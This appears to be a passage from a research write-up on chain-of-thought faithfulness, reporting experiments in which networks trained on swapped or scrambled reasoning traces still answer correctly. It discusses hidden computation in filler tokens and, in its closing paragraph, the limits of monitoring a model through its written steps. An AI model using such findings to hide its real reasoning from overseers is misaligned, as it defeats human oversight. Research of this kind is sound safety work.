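Answering zero every time scores about 15%, so the swapped traces were almost useless on the harder problems. On the easier ones, they were worse than no traces. The benefit of unrelated traces in mazes therefore does not extend to every task, and the content of the steps mattered on these problems.

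Correct answers still followed invalid traces more often on harder problems. For the network trained on correct traces, the share of correct answers that did so rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Luck may explain part of the second figure, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22. At 23 operations, about 2,470 of the 4,096 outputs lacked a correct answer, a valid trace, or both, and 750 of these had the right answer. If 15% of the 2,470 were right by chance, luck would account for about half of the 750.

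### Useful work in invalid steps

The best counter-argument is that a trace can fail the checker and still help the network find the answer. The network trained on the scrambled traces in the table above never wrote a valid trace, but at 23 operations it was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the network trained without traces. Most of its steps were still intact, and the scrambled part still contained names and values.

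The maze checker is just as strict, since one bad step invalidates the whole trace. Suppose a trace has 2,000 tokens, or 400 steps. If a network got one step in 1,900 wrong, with errors independent of each other, about 19% of its traces would be invalid. It would still have learned a lot about searching a maze, and most of its mistakes might not affect the path.

Even meaningless tokens can support computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to solve two hard tasks by writing rows of dots before the answer. The transformers could not solve these tasks when they answered immediately, and they needed special training data to learn to use the dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports similar hidden computation in large language models. When a model had to add two remembered numbers, the first appeared in its hidden states early in the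 filler text, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. A similar examination of the networks trained on swapped traces could show whether they compute the path while writing about another maze.

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that written steps store the state of a computation, and that this state need not match what the words mean to a reader. If so, a checker that interprets the steps literally could reject a trace that is useful to the network. But the meaning of the steps may still matter. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) presents evidence that language models benefit from the content of their reasoning, not its length.

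Removing some of the steps is another way to test what they do. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), researchers deleted parts of language models' reasoning about a board game and had the models choose a move again. Deleting the paragraphs that confirmed the chosen move changed the choice in at most 2.1% of turns. From all the deletions, the researchers conclude that the reasoning influences the move, but not through deep search.

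Valmeekam and colleagues advise against relying on written steps to monitor a model in safety-critical uses, and recommend checking its answers and decisions independently. Puduppully and colleagues are more cautious about what invalid steps mean, noting that a network that writes them may have reasoned usefully and that monitoring them can still be useful.
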